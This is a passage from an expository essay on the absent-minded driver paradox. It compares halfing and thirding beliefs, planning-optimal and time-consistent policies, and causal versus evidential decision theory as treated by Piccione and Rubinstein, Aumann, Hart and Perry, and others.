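Halving keeps the value at 4/3 because it doesn't change the probability of any trip. But the driver has to halve throughout. If he only replaces 3/5 with 2/3 in the thirder's calculation, he gets 2/3 × 4/3 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/9, which is neither 4/3 nor the thirder's answer. As a halfer, he must also believe that if this is the first intersection, he will continue with probability 1/2. The policy is then worth 1/2 × 2 = 1 at the first intersection, and the average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3. So to get 4/3, he needs the same odd belief about an untossed coin that makes halving hard to accept in Beauty's case.

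Schwarz accepts the belief and concludes that anyone who wants to apply decision theory to such cases should be a halfer. He adds that the problem also affects other plans, such as tossing a fair coin at each intersection. That plan is worth 1.25 when evaluated in the bar, but 5/3 by the thirder's calculation on the road, which is more than the 8/5 for the best plan.

A thirder can reply that 8/5 is a correct answer to a different question. Over 900 trips the driver collects 1,200 in all, or 4/3 per trip. The 8/5 is an average over his 1,500 visits to intersections, so it counts a trip twice if he reaches both, and only those trips pay anything. Counting twice was right for the passenger, who holds two tickets on such a trip, but the driver collects only one payoff.

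The difference matters if someone stands at every intersection and offers the driver 1.5 to give up. If he always accepts, he gets 1.5 on every trip. If he compares the offer with 8/5, he refuses it each time and averages 4/3. A thirder can avoid this loss only if he does not treat his expected payoff at an intersection as the value of the whole policy. Grove and Halpern likewise hold that when a player is absentminded, the expected value of a game partway through is not well defined without further assumptions. They argue that plan and action are consistent under some reasonable assumptions, and that the assumptions that justify Piccione and Rubinstein's calculations also remove the appearance of paradox.

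### Whether "this is the first intersection" is an event

Both rules assume that the driver can assign a probability to being at the first intersection. In ordinary probability theory, an event either happens or does not happen on each run of an experiment, and the alternatives that divide up the probability are mutually exclusive. Reaching the first intersection and reaching the second are not mutually exclusive, because one trip can include both. Milano and Perea observe that, from the standpoint of the bar, the second can only happen after the first, which is why it is unclear how the driver should update when he sees an exit. A critic can go further and say that "I am at the first intersection" is not a proper event, since on a trip that passes both it is true at one time and false at another. On this view, the only event left is that the driver comes to some intersection, and he has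 nothing to update on because that was certain all along.

Grove and Halpern's pairs answer part of this objection. Each visit on a trip is to either the first intersection or the second, and the five pairs in the table exclude one another, so one can define the event over visits, though not over trips. But the pairs give no reason to weight them one way rather than the other.

Milano and Perea's second model is an attempt to derive the weights from ordinary updating. It has two moments, one when the driver reaches the first exit and one when he either reaches the second exit or is already on the bad road. Each of the three possible trips includes both moments, with equal probability, which gives six states. For p = 2/3, each moment has probability 1/6 on the trip that ends at the first exit, 1/9 on the trip home and 2/9 on the trip to the motel. When the driver sees an intersection, he can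 rule out the state in which he is already on the bad road. The remaining states have a total probability of 5/6, and those at the first intersection have a total of 1/2, so by Bayes' rule he is there with probability 3/5. The same steps give 1/(1+p) for any policy. Piccione and Rubinstein had sketched a similar derivation for their Example 5.

In this model the driver learns something at the intersection, because he might have been on the bad road by now. Milano and Perea conclude that the change in his beliefs needs no special explanation, and that most writers were wrong to assume he learns nothing.

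The argument depends heavily on its starting point. If the driver moves the 1/6 he has ruled out to the other moment of the same trip, instead of spreading it over all the remaining states, the first intersection gets 2/3, the halving value. He gets the same result if he never counts the time on the bad road as a moment he might be in. Milano and Perea reject both alternatives because either would leave him open to combinations of bets on which he is sure to lose. It is also unclear when he could have held these six probabilities, since in the bar he knows that he is in the bar, and on the road he sees the intersection in front of him.

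Gilboa's version, in which a fair coin decides which of two agents stands at the first intersection, avoids that difficulty. For each agent, "I am at the first intersection" is an ordinary event with probability 1/2 before the trip. An agent at the first intersection always has to act, while an agent at the second has to act only if the other continued, which happens with probability p. An agent who has to act is therefore at the first intersection with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + p/2), which is again 1/(1+p). Nobody disputes this calculation for two people, but a halfer denies that one driver who passes both intersections should reason as if he were one of two people placed there by chance.

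## Reconsidering the whole policy on the road

Suppose the driver leaves the bar planning to continue with probability p = 2/3 at each intersection, then comes to one and asks whether to change his mind. Any new p he picks will apply at this intersection and, if this is the first, at the next one too. To compare values of p, he needs his probability a of being at the first intersection, and he has to decide whether a stays fixed as p varies.

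### Holding the belief fixed

Piccione and Rubinstein keep it the same. A policy is worth 4p − 3p² at the first intersection and 4 − 3p at the second, so the driver's expected payoff is

a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = (7a − 3)/(6a), or at p = 0 if a is below 3/7.

Under thirding, a driver who follows the best plan has a = 3/5, and the formula then gives p = 1/3. Keeping to 2/3 seems to be worth 8/5 and switching to 1/3 9/5, so he switches. But he reasons this way at the first intersection on every trip, so in practice he continues with probability 1/3 throughout and averages 1, the same payoff as always continuing.

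Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy *time consistent* if an agent who follows it never prefers, at any information set he reaches, a different policy for the rest of the problem. With perfect recall, the time-consistent policies are exactly the planning-optimal ones. For the driver, the two differ. If he has been continuing with probability r and is a thirder, his best new p is 2/3 − r/2. Starting from 2/3, he moves to 1/3, then to 1/2, then to 5/12, and each step halves his distance from 4/9. Only p = 4/9 is time consistent. Judged from the bar, it is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the best plan (4/3) and less than tossing a fair coin (5/4).

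The conflict also arises for halfers. A halfer who follows the best plan, which is to continue with probability 2/3, assigns probability a = 2/3 to being at the first intersection. If he puts this into the same formula, he switches to continuing with probability 5/12. The only policy he would keep after reconsidering is p = 1/2.

The formula gives 2/3 only if a = 1, meaning the driver is sure he has not yet passed an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein thought this belief unreasonable. Joseph Halpern, in one of the replies to their paper, assumed that a driver who replans does so the first time he reaches the information set. In their response, Piccione and Rubinstein suggested a possible reason: a driver who wants to change his plan may infer that this is his first opportunity, since he would have taken any earlier one. But then a driver who is content with his plan should also infer that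 he may well have passed the first intersection, since he would have been content there too.

Piccione and Rubinstein offered time consistency as a check on a plan, not as an account of how anyone decides. The check assumes that the driver can bind himself for the rest of the trip, which he would be naive to count on if he knows that he may reconsider at the next intersection.

### Letting the belief move with the policy

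The driver who switches to 1/3 assumes that he used 2/3 at any earlier intersection. Yet he was in the same state of mind there and would have reasoned in the same way. If he would have made the same decision before as he makes now, each p he considers comes with its own probability of being at the first intersection, 1/(1+p). His expected payoff becomes

[(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)]/(1 + p) = (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

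This is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, where it is about 1.67.

| How the driver chooses | p | Worth judged from the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Plans in the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Lets his belief move with p | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Holds his belief fixed and finds a policy that survives | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Holds his belief fixed at 3/5 and switches once | 1/3 | 1.00 |

A common explanation of the 0.53 answer is that it double-counts in the same way as the thirder's 8/5. Every trip that pays anything enters the sum twice, so the numerator, 8p − 6p², is exactly twice the expected payoff calculated at the bar.

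Over 900 trips, lowering p from 2/3 to 1/2 reduces the driver's earnings from 1,200 to 1,125 and his visits from 1,500 to 1,350. If he credits each visit with the full payoff of its trip, the average per visit rises from 1.6 to 1.67.

Doubling alone would not change the best p. If a sponsor paid the driver the trip's payoff once for every intersection he came to, he would average 8p − 6p² per trip, which is still highest at p = 2/3. The problem comes from dividing by 1 + p, the average number of visits, which depends on his choice. A trip that ends in the disastrous area includes one visit instead of two, so it gets half the weight of any other trip, and leaving early looks less harmful than it is. The 0.53 answer would be right if someone drew one visit at random from a long series of trips and paid the driver for the trip it belonged to.

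The passenger who buys $100 tickets at intersections is another test, because he really does have a separate stake at each visit. His break-even price is $33.33. Suppose the tickets cost $35 and he reasons as the 0.53 driver does, using thirding and assuming that buying here means buying at both intersections. If he is at the first, he expects to lose $2.50 on the whole trip, and if he is at the second, he expects to gain $30. Thirding weights these by 2/3 and 1/3, so he expects to gain $8.33 and buys, although the policy loses an average of $2.50 per trip. He would buy at any price below $40. Thirding already gives extra weight to the trips on which he buys two tickets, and he then counts both tickets as well. If he valued only the ticket in front of him, he would correctly refuse.

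In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) proved a general result of this kind for variants of Sleeping Beauty. A thirder who credits each decision only with what it causes gets the highest average payoff if her choices do not affect how often she wakes or what she then knows, and if each choice adds a separate amount to the total. The passenger's purchases meet both conditions. The driver's choices meet neither, so the result does not apply to him. But the passenger's mistake shows that the double count is a fault in the method and not just an oddity of the driver's payoffs.

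A driver can also avoid the double count by halving. If he follows the halving rule of Tewolde and colleagues throughout, each policy has the same value as it did at the bar, and he chooses p = 2/3. If he keeps the thirder's calculation and changes only the probability of being at the first intersection, to 1 − p/2, he chooses p ≈ 0.58.

### A best plan that needs no coin

One might suspect that the conflict has something to do with randomising, since the driver's best plan requires it and he does badly without it. Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 4 rules this out. The agent has two information sets and chooses L or R at each. If he chooses L on his first visit to the first set, he visits it again, and after that he comes to the second set. He gets 1 for choosing L all three times, 3 for choosing L and then R at the first set followed by R at the second, and 0 for anything else. If x and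 y are his probabilities of choosing L at the two sets, his expected payoff is

x²y + 3x(1 − x)(1 − y).

This is linear in y, so either y = 1 or y = 0 is optimal. With y = 1 he gets x², which is at most 1, and with y = 0 he gets 3x(1 − x), which is at most 3/4. The best plan is to choose L every time, which gives a payoff of 1.

Under this plan he visits the first set twice, and thirding and halving both give each visit probability 1/2. If he now considers choosing R from here on, he expects 0 if this is his first visit and 3 if it is his second, an average of 1.5, so he abandons the plan. Since he does so on his first visit, he gets 0.

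Letting the agent's belief change with the policy reduces the temptation to switch but doesn't quite remove it. By that method, choosing L with probability 0.41 at the first set and always choosing R at the second seems to be worth 1.03, but evaluated from the start it is worth 0.73. The agent gives up an optimal plan that was simple and deterministic for one that lowers his expected payoff by more than a quarter.

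### A program that can replace itself

In their response to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein proposed a test based on this conflict. They imagined a program that computes the rational policy for any problem with the same structure as the driver's. The driver runs it at each intersection, where it takes the three payoffs and returns a probability of continuing. It then prompts him to type Y to carry out the result, or N to erase the program and install another that always continues with some stated probability p*. If the program computes the rational policy, it seems that he should type Y whatever p* is.

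Suppose the program returns 2/3 and the driver believes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection. He then assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first intersection, and any p* between 0 and 2/3 looks better to him than 2/3. The only answer that would never give him a reason to type N is 4/9.

However, a driver who types N at the first intersection erases the program, so it cannot ask him again at the second. If he is the sort of driver who types N, he can infer from being asked that he is at the first intersection, where 2/3 is the best policy and he should type Y. If he is the sort who types Y, he may be at either intersection and has a reason to type N. The driver without a coin faces the same circularity. The argument for N therefore assumes that he would have typed Y at the first intersection, in the same situation and with the same reasons.

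Piccione and Rubinstein did not claim that the test vindicates 4/9, and said it is easy to devise another that 4/9 fails. One such test is to put the question to the driver in the bar, who would replace a program that returns 4/9 with one that returns 2/3. They took the exercise as further evidence that the standard model leaves too much open.

### The case for 0.53

Milano and Perea defend 0.53 as the right choice on the road. They derive it from their model with two moments, in which a driver who sees an intersection learns that he is not already on the bad road. After this update, each of the two moments on a trip to the motel has probability p²/(1+p), and each of the two on a trip home has probability (p − p²)/(1+p). Multiplying these probabilities by the payoffs and adding the results gives (8p − 6p²)/(1+p) again.

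They agree that 2/3 is best in the bar, and they see no inconsistency in switching to 0.53 on the road, because the driver has learned something in between. He should choose 2/3 if he has to choose in advance, and 0.53 if he is free to choose on the road. They doubt that he can rationally commit to either, because at every intersection he would regret having committed to 2/3, and committing to 0.53 would look wrong to him when he did it. They also find it natural that if he changes his mind at one intersection he makes the same change at the other, since he reasons with the same resources at both.

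That last point seems right, but it creates a difficulty for the rest of the argument. New information ordinarily justifies a new plan when the agent's choice doesn't affect whether he gets the information. In Milano and Perea's model, the driver's probability of seeing an intersection at a randomly chosen moment is (1+p)/2, and his expected payoff on seeing one is 4p − 3p² divided by this number. He can therefore raise this payoff by lowering his chance of being at an intersection. A lower p puts him on the bad road more often, but his calculation leaves out part of the resulting loss, because seeing an intersection rules out his being on the bad road at the second moment.

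Milano and Perea's other argument concerns bets. A *Dutch strategy* is a set of bets, offered at different times, that someone accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a halfer continues with probability 2/3 and believes, both in the bar and on the road, that he has a 2/3 probability of ending at home or the motel. In the bar he accepts a bet that pays him $19 if he ends at home or the motel and costs him $22 if he ends on the bad road. At each intersection he accepts another bet that costs him $10 if he ends at home or the motel and pays him $21 if he ends on the bad road. If he reaches home or the motel, he wins $19 and loses $10 twice, for a net loss of $1. If he ends on the bad road, he loses $22 and wins $21, which is also a net loss of $1.

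Their theorem covers all pairs of bets of this form. The driver is safe from a sure loss exactly when the odds he gives for ending up at home or the motel are twice as high on the road as they were in the bar. Thirding doubles the odds in this way for every probability of continuing, p, strictly between 0 and 1. A thirder who continues with probability 2/3 is therefore as safe as one who continues with probability 0.53, so the theorem supports thirding but doesn't favour either policy.

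Milano and Perea get from the beliefs to 0.53 by having the driver choose p for both intersections at once. In the betting argument, they have him consider only the bet in front of him, on the ground that he has no immediate control over the other. If he considered the bets at both intersections together, he could suffer a sure loss himself. Consider a thirder with p = 2/3, who on the road gives probability 4/5 to ending at home or the motel. At each intersection, someone offers him a bet that pays $10 if he ends at either place and costs him $79 if he does not. He assumes that he will accept at every visit, so he expects to gain 4/5 × $20 − 1/5 × $79 = $0.20, and he accepts. In the bar he had already taken a favorable bet that cost him $21 if he ended at home or the motel and paid $78 if he did not, so he is again certain to lose a dollar overall.

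The halfer, by contrast, avoids his losing bets if he assumes that accepting once means accepting at both intersections. He then counts the $10 loss twice and refuses. Conitzer notes that some writers have defended halfers this way, particularly halfers who adopt evidential decision theory.

### Whether there is one right answer

In *More Absentmindedness*, Lipman (1997) objected to a view that he thought much of the debate took for granted, "that there is one true way to model the perceptions" of a forgetful agent. Piccione and Rubinstein report that he described a driver who assumes that he will also follow the policy he picks now at any later intersection, which leads to 4/9. They also cite arguments by Lipman and the game theorist Ken Binmore that a policy other than the planned one can be reasonable. Binmore held that the right way to proceed will stay mysterious until theorists have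 satisfactory models of the procedures players use to reason. Piccione and Rubinstein agreed with both, and saw no reason to rule out in advance that a driver might reconsider more than his present act.

A small change to the story shows that they have a point. Suppose the driver normally follows his plan without thinking, but at each intersection there is the same small chance that he notices what he is doing and can choose a new p for the rest of the way. He gets at most one such opportunity per trip. He has used 2/3 at any earlier intersection, so about three fifths of these opportunities come at the first. Switching to 1/3 then earns him 9/5 on average instead of 8/5, and when he was planning in the bar he would have approved of the switch. This driver is correct to hold his belief fixed at 3/5. The original driver is wrong to do so because he reconsiders at every intersection, and so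 never follows the plan from which he calculated the 3/5.

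## Reconsidering only the present act

A driver who picks a new p for the rest of the trip assumes that his decision at one intersection also settles what he will do at the next. Aumann, Hart and Perry rejected that assumption in *The Absent-Minded Driver*. Piccione and Rubinstein quote them as saying that the driver at an intersection can determine "the action only there, and not at the other intersection". Aumann, Hart and Perry add that "whatever reasoning obtains at one must obtain also at the other", and that the driver knows this. He therefore takes his action at the other intersection as given while he decides what to do here, and accepts a conclusion only if he could also have reached it there.

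The policies that survive this reasoning are the CDT equilibria, which Aumann and colleagues call action-optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same approach in their original paper, after discussions with Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson. They called it "modified multiself" because the driver treats himself at the other intersection as a "twin-self" whose behaviour is already settled.

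### The value of a single act

Let p be the probability with which the driver continues now, and q the probability he assigns to continuing at the other intersection. If he is at the first intersection, he reaches the second with probability p, and his expected payoff from there is 4 − 3q. If he is at the second, his expected payoff is 4 − 3p.

He also needs a probability for each location. He can be at the second intersection now only if he continued at the first, and he did that with probability q. Thirding therefore gives the first intersection 1/(1+q) and the second q/(1+q), whatever he decides now. Savage's requirement that states not depend on acts, which failed when the driver was choosing a whole policy, holds for the single act. The value of continuing now with probability p is

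[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)]/(1 + q).

With q fixed, this is a straight line in p with slope (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). The slope is positive when q is below 2/3, so the driver should continue for sure, and negative when q is above 2/3, so he should exit for sure.

| Expected of himself elsewhere, q | Probability of first intersection | Value of exiting now | Value of continuing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
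| 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 8/5 | 8/5 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom row is the original puzzle without a coin. The driver expects to continue everywhere and finds that exiting now would double his payoff. In the top row, he expects to exit everywhere, so he must be at the first intersection, and continuing now would get him home.

He also knows that he reasons alike at both intersections, which rules out every value of q except 2/3. Suppose he expects q = 1/2. He concludes that he should continue for sure, but he would have drawn the same conclusion at the other intersection, so his expectation was wrong. If he expects q = 2/3, exiting gives him 4 with probability 2/5, while continuing is worth 2 with probability 3/5 and 1 with probability 2/5. Both have an expected value of 8/5, and so does any mixture of them. He therefore has no reason to depart from the plan he made in the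 bar, though he has no positive reason to keep to it either.

The driver who arrived at 0.53 set p equal to q before looking for the best value, which turns the formula above into (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). Aumann and colleagues instead have him find the best p for a fixed q, and only then require the two to be equal.

If the driver chooses for the rest of the trip and holds his belief fixed, the only policy he would have no reason to change is continuing with probability 4/9. This differs from the result of reconsidering only the present act because he counts the loss at the second intersection twice, once when he foresees it from the first and once when he is there. Suppose he has been continuing with probability q and considers raising it slightly. At the first intersection, the rise is worth 4 − 3q per unit. At the second, it lowers his payoff by 3 per unit, which thirding weights by q relative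 to the first. If only the present act changes, the total is 4 − 3q − 3q, or 4 − 6q, which is zero at q = 2/3. If the change also applies to the next intersection, a driver at the first subtracts a further 3q for what he expects to lose at the second. The total is then 4 − 9q, which is zero at q = 4/9.

### Why a best plan always passes

The plan made at the bar and the decision made on the road agree whatever the driver's payoffs. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that in any problem with a single forgetful agent, every planning-optimal policy is a CDT equilibrium (their Proposition 3). Aumann, Hart and Perry also call this agreement "a general phenomenon" in *The Forgetful Passenger*.

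Counting over many trips shows why. A driver who tosses a fair coin at each intersection makes, on average, 1,350 visits in 900 trips and earns 1,125. By the table, continuing on a single visit is worth 2/3 more than exiting. If he raises his probability of continuing from 0.5 to 0.51, he turns about 13.5 exits into continuations, so he should earn about 9 more. He actually earns 8.73 more. The shortfall comes from trips on which both choices change, and it becomes negligible compared with the gain as the adjustment gets smaller. So whenever one act would be better than another on a single visit, a policy that uses it slightly more often must be better as judged from the bar. If no policy is better than his current one, no single act can be better either.

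The proof makes this exact by giving each act at the information set its own symbol. Write c for the driver's probability of continuing and e for his probability of exiting, and for the moment ignore the fact that they add up to 1. He gets home by continuing once and exiting once, and reaches the motel by continuing twice, so his planning payoff is

V = 4ce + c².

The slope of V in c is 4e + 2c, and its slope in e is 4c. At c = q and e = 1 − q, the slopes are 4 − 2q and 4q. Dividing each by 1 + q, the expected number of visits, gives (4 − 2q)/(1 + q) and 4q/(1 + q). These are the values of continuing and exiting in the table.

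This works in general because of the product rule of calculus. If the probability of a course of events contains the factor c several times, its slope in c is a sum with one term for each occurrence. Each term replaces that occurrence with 1 and leaves the others unchanged, which amounts to supposing that the agent performs the act for certain on that visit and follows his policy on every other. The slope of his expected payoff is therefore the sum, over all the visits he might make, of the probability of reaching the visit times the payoff he should expect if he performs the act there.

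Thirding gives each visit a probability equal to its chance of being reached divided by the expected number of visits. The causal value of an act is therefore the rate at which the planning payoff V changes with that act's probability, divided by the expected number of visits. This divisor is the same for every act at the information set, so it doesn't affect which act is best. If some act had a higher causal value than one the policy uses, shifting a little probability to it from the other would raise V. So if a policy is planning-optimal, no act has a higher causal value than the acts it uses.

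The divisor also shows why the 8/5 does no harm here, although it misleads a driver who takes it as the expected payoff of the whole trip. To choose between exiting and continuing, the driver only has to compare their values, and both are inflated equally.

The agent in Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 4, whose best plan is to choose L three times in a row, also keeps to his plan. He was tempted to abandon it because he imagined switching to R at both of his information sets, which seemed to be worth 1.5. If he considers choosing R only on the present visit, he expects a payoff of 0. On his first visit, R leads to a payoff of 0 whatever he does next. On his second, the planned L follows R, and the payoff is again 0.

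Aumann and colleagues note that for the passenger who buys $30 tickets, buying at the current intersection is better whatever he does at the other one. His tickets pay out separately, and each is worth $33.33 to him. But the driver's two choices interact, so he has to know q before he can say which act is better.

The proof assumes that the agent can move a small amount of probability from one act to another. A driver without a coin cannot do this, so the result fails for him. His best plan is always to continue, yet exiting on a single visit is worth 2 and continuing only 1. That comparison is correct for a single visit. If he could exit at one intersection in a hundred, chosen at random, he would earn nearly 18 more over 900 trips than by always continuing. But without a coin, his only other policy is to exit every time, which earns him nothing. The response of Aumann and colleagues therefore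 does not resolve the version without a coin.

A policy can be a CDT equilibrium without being the best plan. Wei Dai's post on the problem reports that an equilibrium satisfies the same first-order conditions as a planning-optimal policy, but not the same sufficient conditions.

### Why the argument needs thirding

When the driver with the fair coin raised his probability of continuing to 0.51, about 9 of the 13.5 changed choices were at the first intersection and 4.5 at the second. A thirder's probabilities for the two intersections have the same 2:1 ratio, because he gives each intersection its share of all visits, so his estimate of the gain was correct. If he had used the halving probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 in the same calculation, he would have expected to gain about 15 instead of 9, because he would have given too little weight to the second intersection, where continuing lowers his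 payoff.

Under the best plan, the error is large enough to change his decision. With q = 2/3, halving gives the first intersection probability 2/3. Exiting is then worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, and continuing is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, so he would want to continue for sure. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that their result fails for halving beliefs. The argument shows only that a driver who evaluates single acts this way must weight his locations by visits to agree with his earlier plan. A halfer can fairly complain that this doesn't show thirding to be true.

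### Other routes to two thirds

Piccione and Rubinstein sorted the replies to their paper by whether each reply allows for a planning stage and by how much of his later behaviour the driver can control. Aumann, Hart and Perry include a planning stage, which they need because they hold that an absent-minded driver can coordinate his acts only before he starts out. On the road he can check that continuing with probability 2/3 is still optimal, but he does not choose that probability again.

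Gilboa's argument doesn't involve planning. A fair coin decides the order of his two agents, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If they continue with probabilities a and b, their expected payoff is 2a + 2b − 3ab, which has slope 2 − 3b in a. The agent who chooses a has to act with probability (1 + b)/2. Dividing the slope by this probability gives (4 − 6b)/(1 + b), which is the driver's slope with b in place of q. Lipman was therefore right to say that Gilboa and Aumann, Hart and Perry were making essentially the same argument.

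Lipman also thought that Gilboa's version very clearly resolved Grove and Halpern's puzzle about why the trip seems to be worth more once the driver is on the road. The arithmetic supports this. If both agents continue with probability 2/3, each has a 1/6 chance of never acting because the other is at the first intersection and exits, which gives a payoff of 0. An agent who has to act learns that this has not happened, and this good news is an ordinary reason for the trip's value to rise from 5/6 × 8/5 = 4/3 to 8/5.

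But Gilboa's game has more than one equilibrium. The agents' best plan, in which one always continues and the other always exits for an average of 2, is also an equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing only his own behaviour. The driver cannot follow this plan because he cannot tell the intersections apart, and so cannot know which role to play. To recover 2/3, we must consider only equilibria in which both agents behave alike. Aumann, Hart and Perry have a reason for that restriction, since a single person reasons the same way both times, but in a game between two separate agents it has to be an added assumption.

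Piccione and Rubinstein used the asymmetric equilibrium as one argument against Gilboa. They also objected to his claim that "the language of agents is appropriate whenever a dynamic game is concerned". This language rules out by definition the possibility that the driver controls his act at a later intersection, which is the point in dispute. And they found it hard to believe that anyone would think of the drive as involving two selves, each equally likely to act first.

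Battigalli allows the driver somewhat more control. In his view, an agent who reconsiders can change his present act and also what he would do at any information set that he would never have reached under his original plan. He can't change what he will do at later points that he does reach under the plan, because he will assume there that he has kept to it, as in the match-nature game. Battigalli argues that an agent uses a plan both as a set of instructions and as a way to coordinate what he expects of himself at different times.

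The extra freedom matters in other problems. Suppose someone plans to stop at once, but going on would lead him to a second choice that he must make without remembering exactly how he got there. If he ever faces that choice, he can tell that he has dropped his plan, and he may work out which better plan has replaced it. Battigalli shows that in such a case, a plan to stop at once passes his test only if it is optimal. The driver gains nothing from this freedom, because he reaches an intersection whatever his plan. He controls only his present act, so Battigalli's test gives the same answer as Aumann, Hart and Perry's.

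Piccione and Rubinstein replied that an agent who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on orders. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but able to tell them whether to fire, and someone who reads a report too detailed to memorise may remember only its conclusion. This reply works well where the agent has forgotten a chance event, as in the match-nature game, but it helps the driver less. If he resolved at the first intersection to continue with probability 1/3 from then on, and remembered at the next one that he had done so, he would know that he was at the second. The problem forbids such reminders, just as it forbids a pencil mark on the dashboard. A new p can carry over without revealing where he is only if he applies it without being aware of it, as with a dial that he turns once and never reads.

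In *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997), Joseph Halpern assumes that any replanning happens on the first visit to the information set. The driver can then choose p for the rest of the trip and still arrive at 2/3, because his calculation is the same as in the bar. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Halpern proved that under this assumption the time-consistent policies are exactly the optimal ones for a class of problems that includes the driver's.

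Halpern keeps the driver's control over both intersections but gives up the thirding belief, while Aumann, Hart and Perry do the opposite. Halpern's assumption would suit a driver who gets one chance to revise his plan and knows that it comes at the first intersection. It does not suit a driver who deliberates at every intersection. If he follows the best plan, two fifths of his visits are to the second intersection, and on each of those he would be wrongly certain that he was at the first. The other half of Halpern's paper may be more useful. It proposes a richer model in which one can state what the agent knows about the strategy he is using, which an information set does not specify. Piccione and Rubinstein singled out the paper as the only reply that tried to extend the standard model in this direction.

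In *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz accepted that the driver evaluates his strategy differently once he is on the road, even though he expected his circumstances to change. Rabinowicz concluded that the danger of this giving the driver a reason to abandon the strategy is "only apparent". He regarded his diagnosis as close to that of Aumann, Hart and Perry, although he reached it by a different analysis. The driver can revise his estimate of the plan's value from 4/3 to 8/5 without finding any act that is worth more.

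### Is the other act really fixed?

Piccione and Rubinstein agreed that this approach yields 2/3, having proved the general result themselves, but denied that it is the only correct way to reason. An agent with perfect recall can work backwards, settling his last decision first and then the one before it, and at each point his beliefs do not depend on his earlier choices. The driver cannot do this, because the same information set comes both first and last, and his beliefs about where he is depend on how he behaves there. For him, they wrote, the independence of beliefs and actions from previous choices is "an additional assumption". They also considered the opposite assumption, that a single self acts at the information set and expects to follow on any later visit whatever rule he adopts now, which leads to 4/9. They found some appeal in both assumptions and thought neither universally valid.

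Aumann, Hart and Perry granted that "one can imagine scenarios for which these observations do not hold", but complained that Piccione and Rubinstein had yet to produce an explicit scenario that displays a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein compared this to demanding a real example of the barber in the logical puzzle, whose customers are exactly the people who never shave themselves. Such a barber cannot exist, because he would have to shave himself if and only if he did not. Piccione and Rubinstein said they had supplied a scenario, if a scenario may include a description of how the driver reasons. If his reasoning must follow from assumptions that guarantee consistency, they said, no paradox will appear.

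The complaint still has some force for the driver who normally follows his plan without thinking and has at most one chance per trip to notice and reset p. His decision also governs what he does at the next intersection, so the premise of Aumann, Hart and Perry fails for him. But while still in the bar, he would have approved of the change, so his plan and his choice do not conflict. A conflict requires a driver who deliberates afresh at each intersection yet believes that his present decision will bind him at the next, and it is hard to see what would justify that belief.

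Piccione and Rubinstein had a sharper reply to the charge that control over the other intersection would require a "mysterious psychic process". They asked what mysterious process leads the driver to believe that a change in his present act "is only a one shot event and is no evidence about future behavior", when he will face identical circumstances later. This is a real problem for Aumann, Hart and Perry. A driver who knows that he reasons the same way at both intersections also knows that he would never depart from his plan at only one. Yet the formula for the value of his act describes such a departure whenever p differs from q.

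The best defence of the fixed q separates evidence from control. If the driver exits here, that may be excellent evidence that he exits elsewhere, but it does not make him do so. *Absentminded driver*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, notes that his two decisions are correlated only through his imperfect memory, with no outside party predicting what he will do. CDT tells him to ignore this correlation when he compares acts, so a causal theory should be expected to hold q fixed. That does not settle whether he ought to ignore it. But if identical circumstances are a reason to link his acts, they are as much a reason to link his present act to an earlier one as to a later one. The argument for 4/9 applies a new p at the next intersection but holds fixed the driver's past conduct, and hence his belief about where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein's question is therefore an objection to their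 own alternative as well.

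## Causal and evidential choice under each view of the probabilities

A driver who follows CDT has no reason to leave the plan he made in the bar if he is a thirder, but would rather continue for sure if he is a halfer. So neither CDT nor a rule for his beliefs is enough on its own to settle what he should do at an intersection. Wolfgang Schwarz argued in 2008 that the driver should simply be a halfer. By 2015 he held that the solution depends both on the choice between causal and evidential decision theory and on the choice between halfing and thirding, and that the four combinations all behave differently. Piccione and Rubinstein had earlier debated the same problem with Aumann, Hart and Perry without mentioning causal or evidential decision theory.

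### The four combinations

If the driver uses thirding, causal choice leaves p = 2/3 as the only policy he can keep to, while evidential choice leads him to a p of about 0.53.

An evidential halfer who considers some p assumes that he continues with that probability at both intersections. Halving gives each trip the probability it had in the bar, so he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is 4p − 3p², as it was in the bar, and he chooses 2/3. Schwarz reached the same formula by going through the intersections one at a time. A halfer gives the first intersection probability 1 − p/2 and believes that he will continue from there with probability p/(2 − p). The second intersection is worth 4 − 3p once he is there, so the total is

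(1 − p/2) × p/(2 − p) × (4 − 3p) + p/2 × (4 − 3p) = p(4 − 3p).

A causal halfer holds fixed q, the probability of continuing that he expects of himself at the other intersection. He thinks he is at the second intersection with probability q/2, so exiting now is worth 4 × q/2 = 2q. Continuing is worth 4 − 3q at the first intersection and 1 at the second, for an average of

(1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) + q/2 = 4 − (9/2)q + (3/2)q².

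The two acts are equally good when 3q² − 13q + 8 = 0, which gives q = (13 − √73)/6, or about 0.74. If he thinks his probability of continuing is lower than this, he should continue for sure, and if he thinks it is higher, he should exit for sure. The figure is above 2/3 because halving gives too little weight to the second intersection.

However, he cannot settle on 0.74 as a causal thirder can settle on 2/3. With q at 0.74, exiting and continuing each seem to be worth about 1.49, but tossing a coin that continues with probability 0.74 seems to be worth only 1.32. One would expect a mixture of two equally good acts to be as good as either, but the halfer believes that if he tosses the coin at the first intersection, he will continue with probability only 0.59, whereas if he firmly decides to continue, he certainly will.

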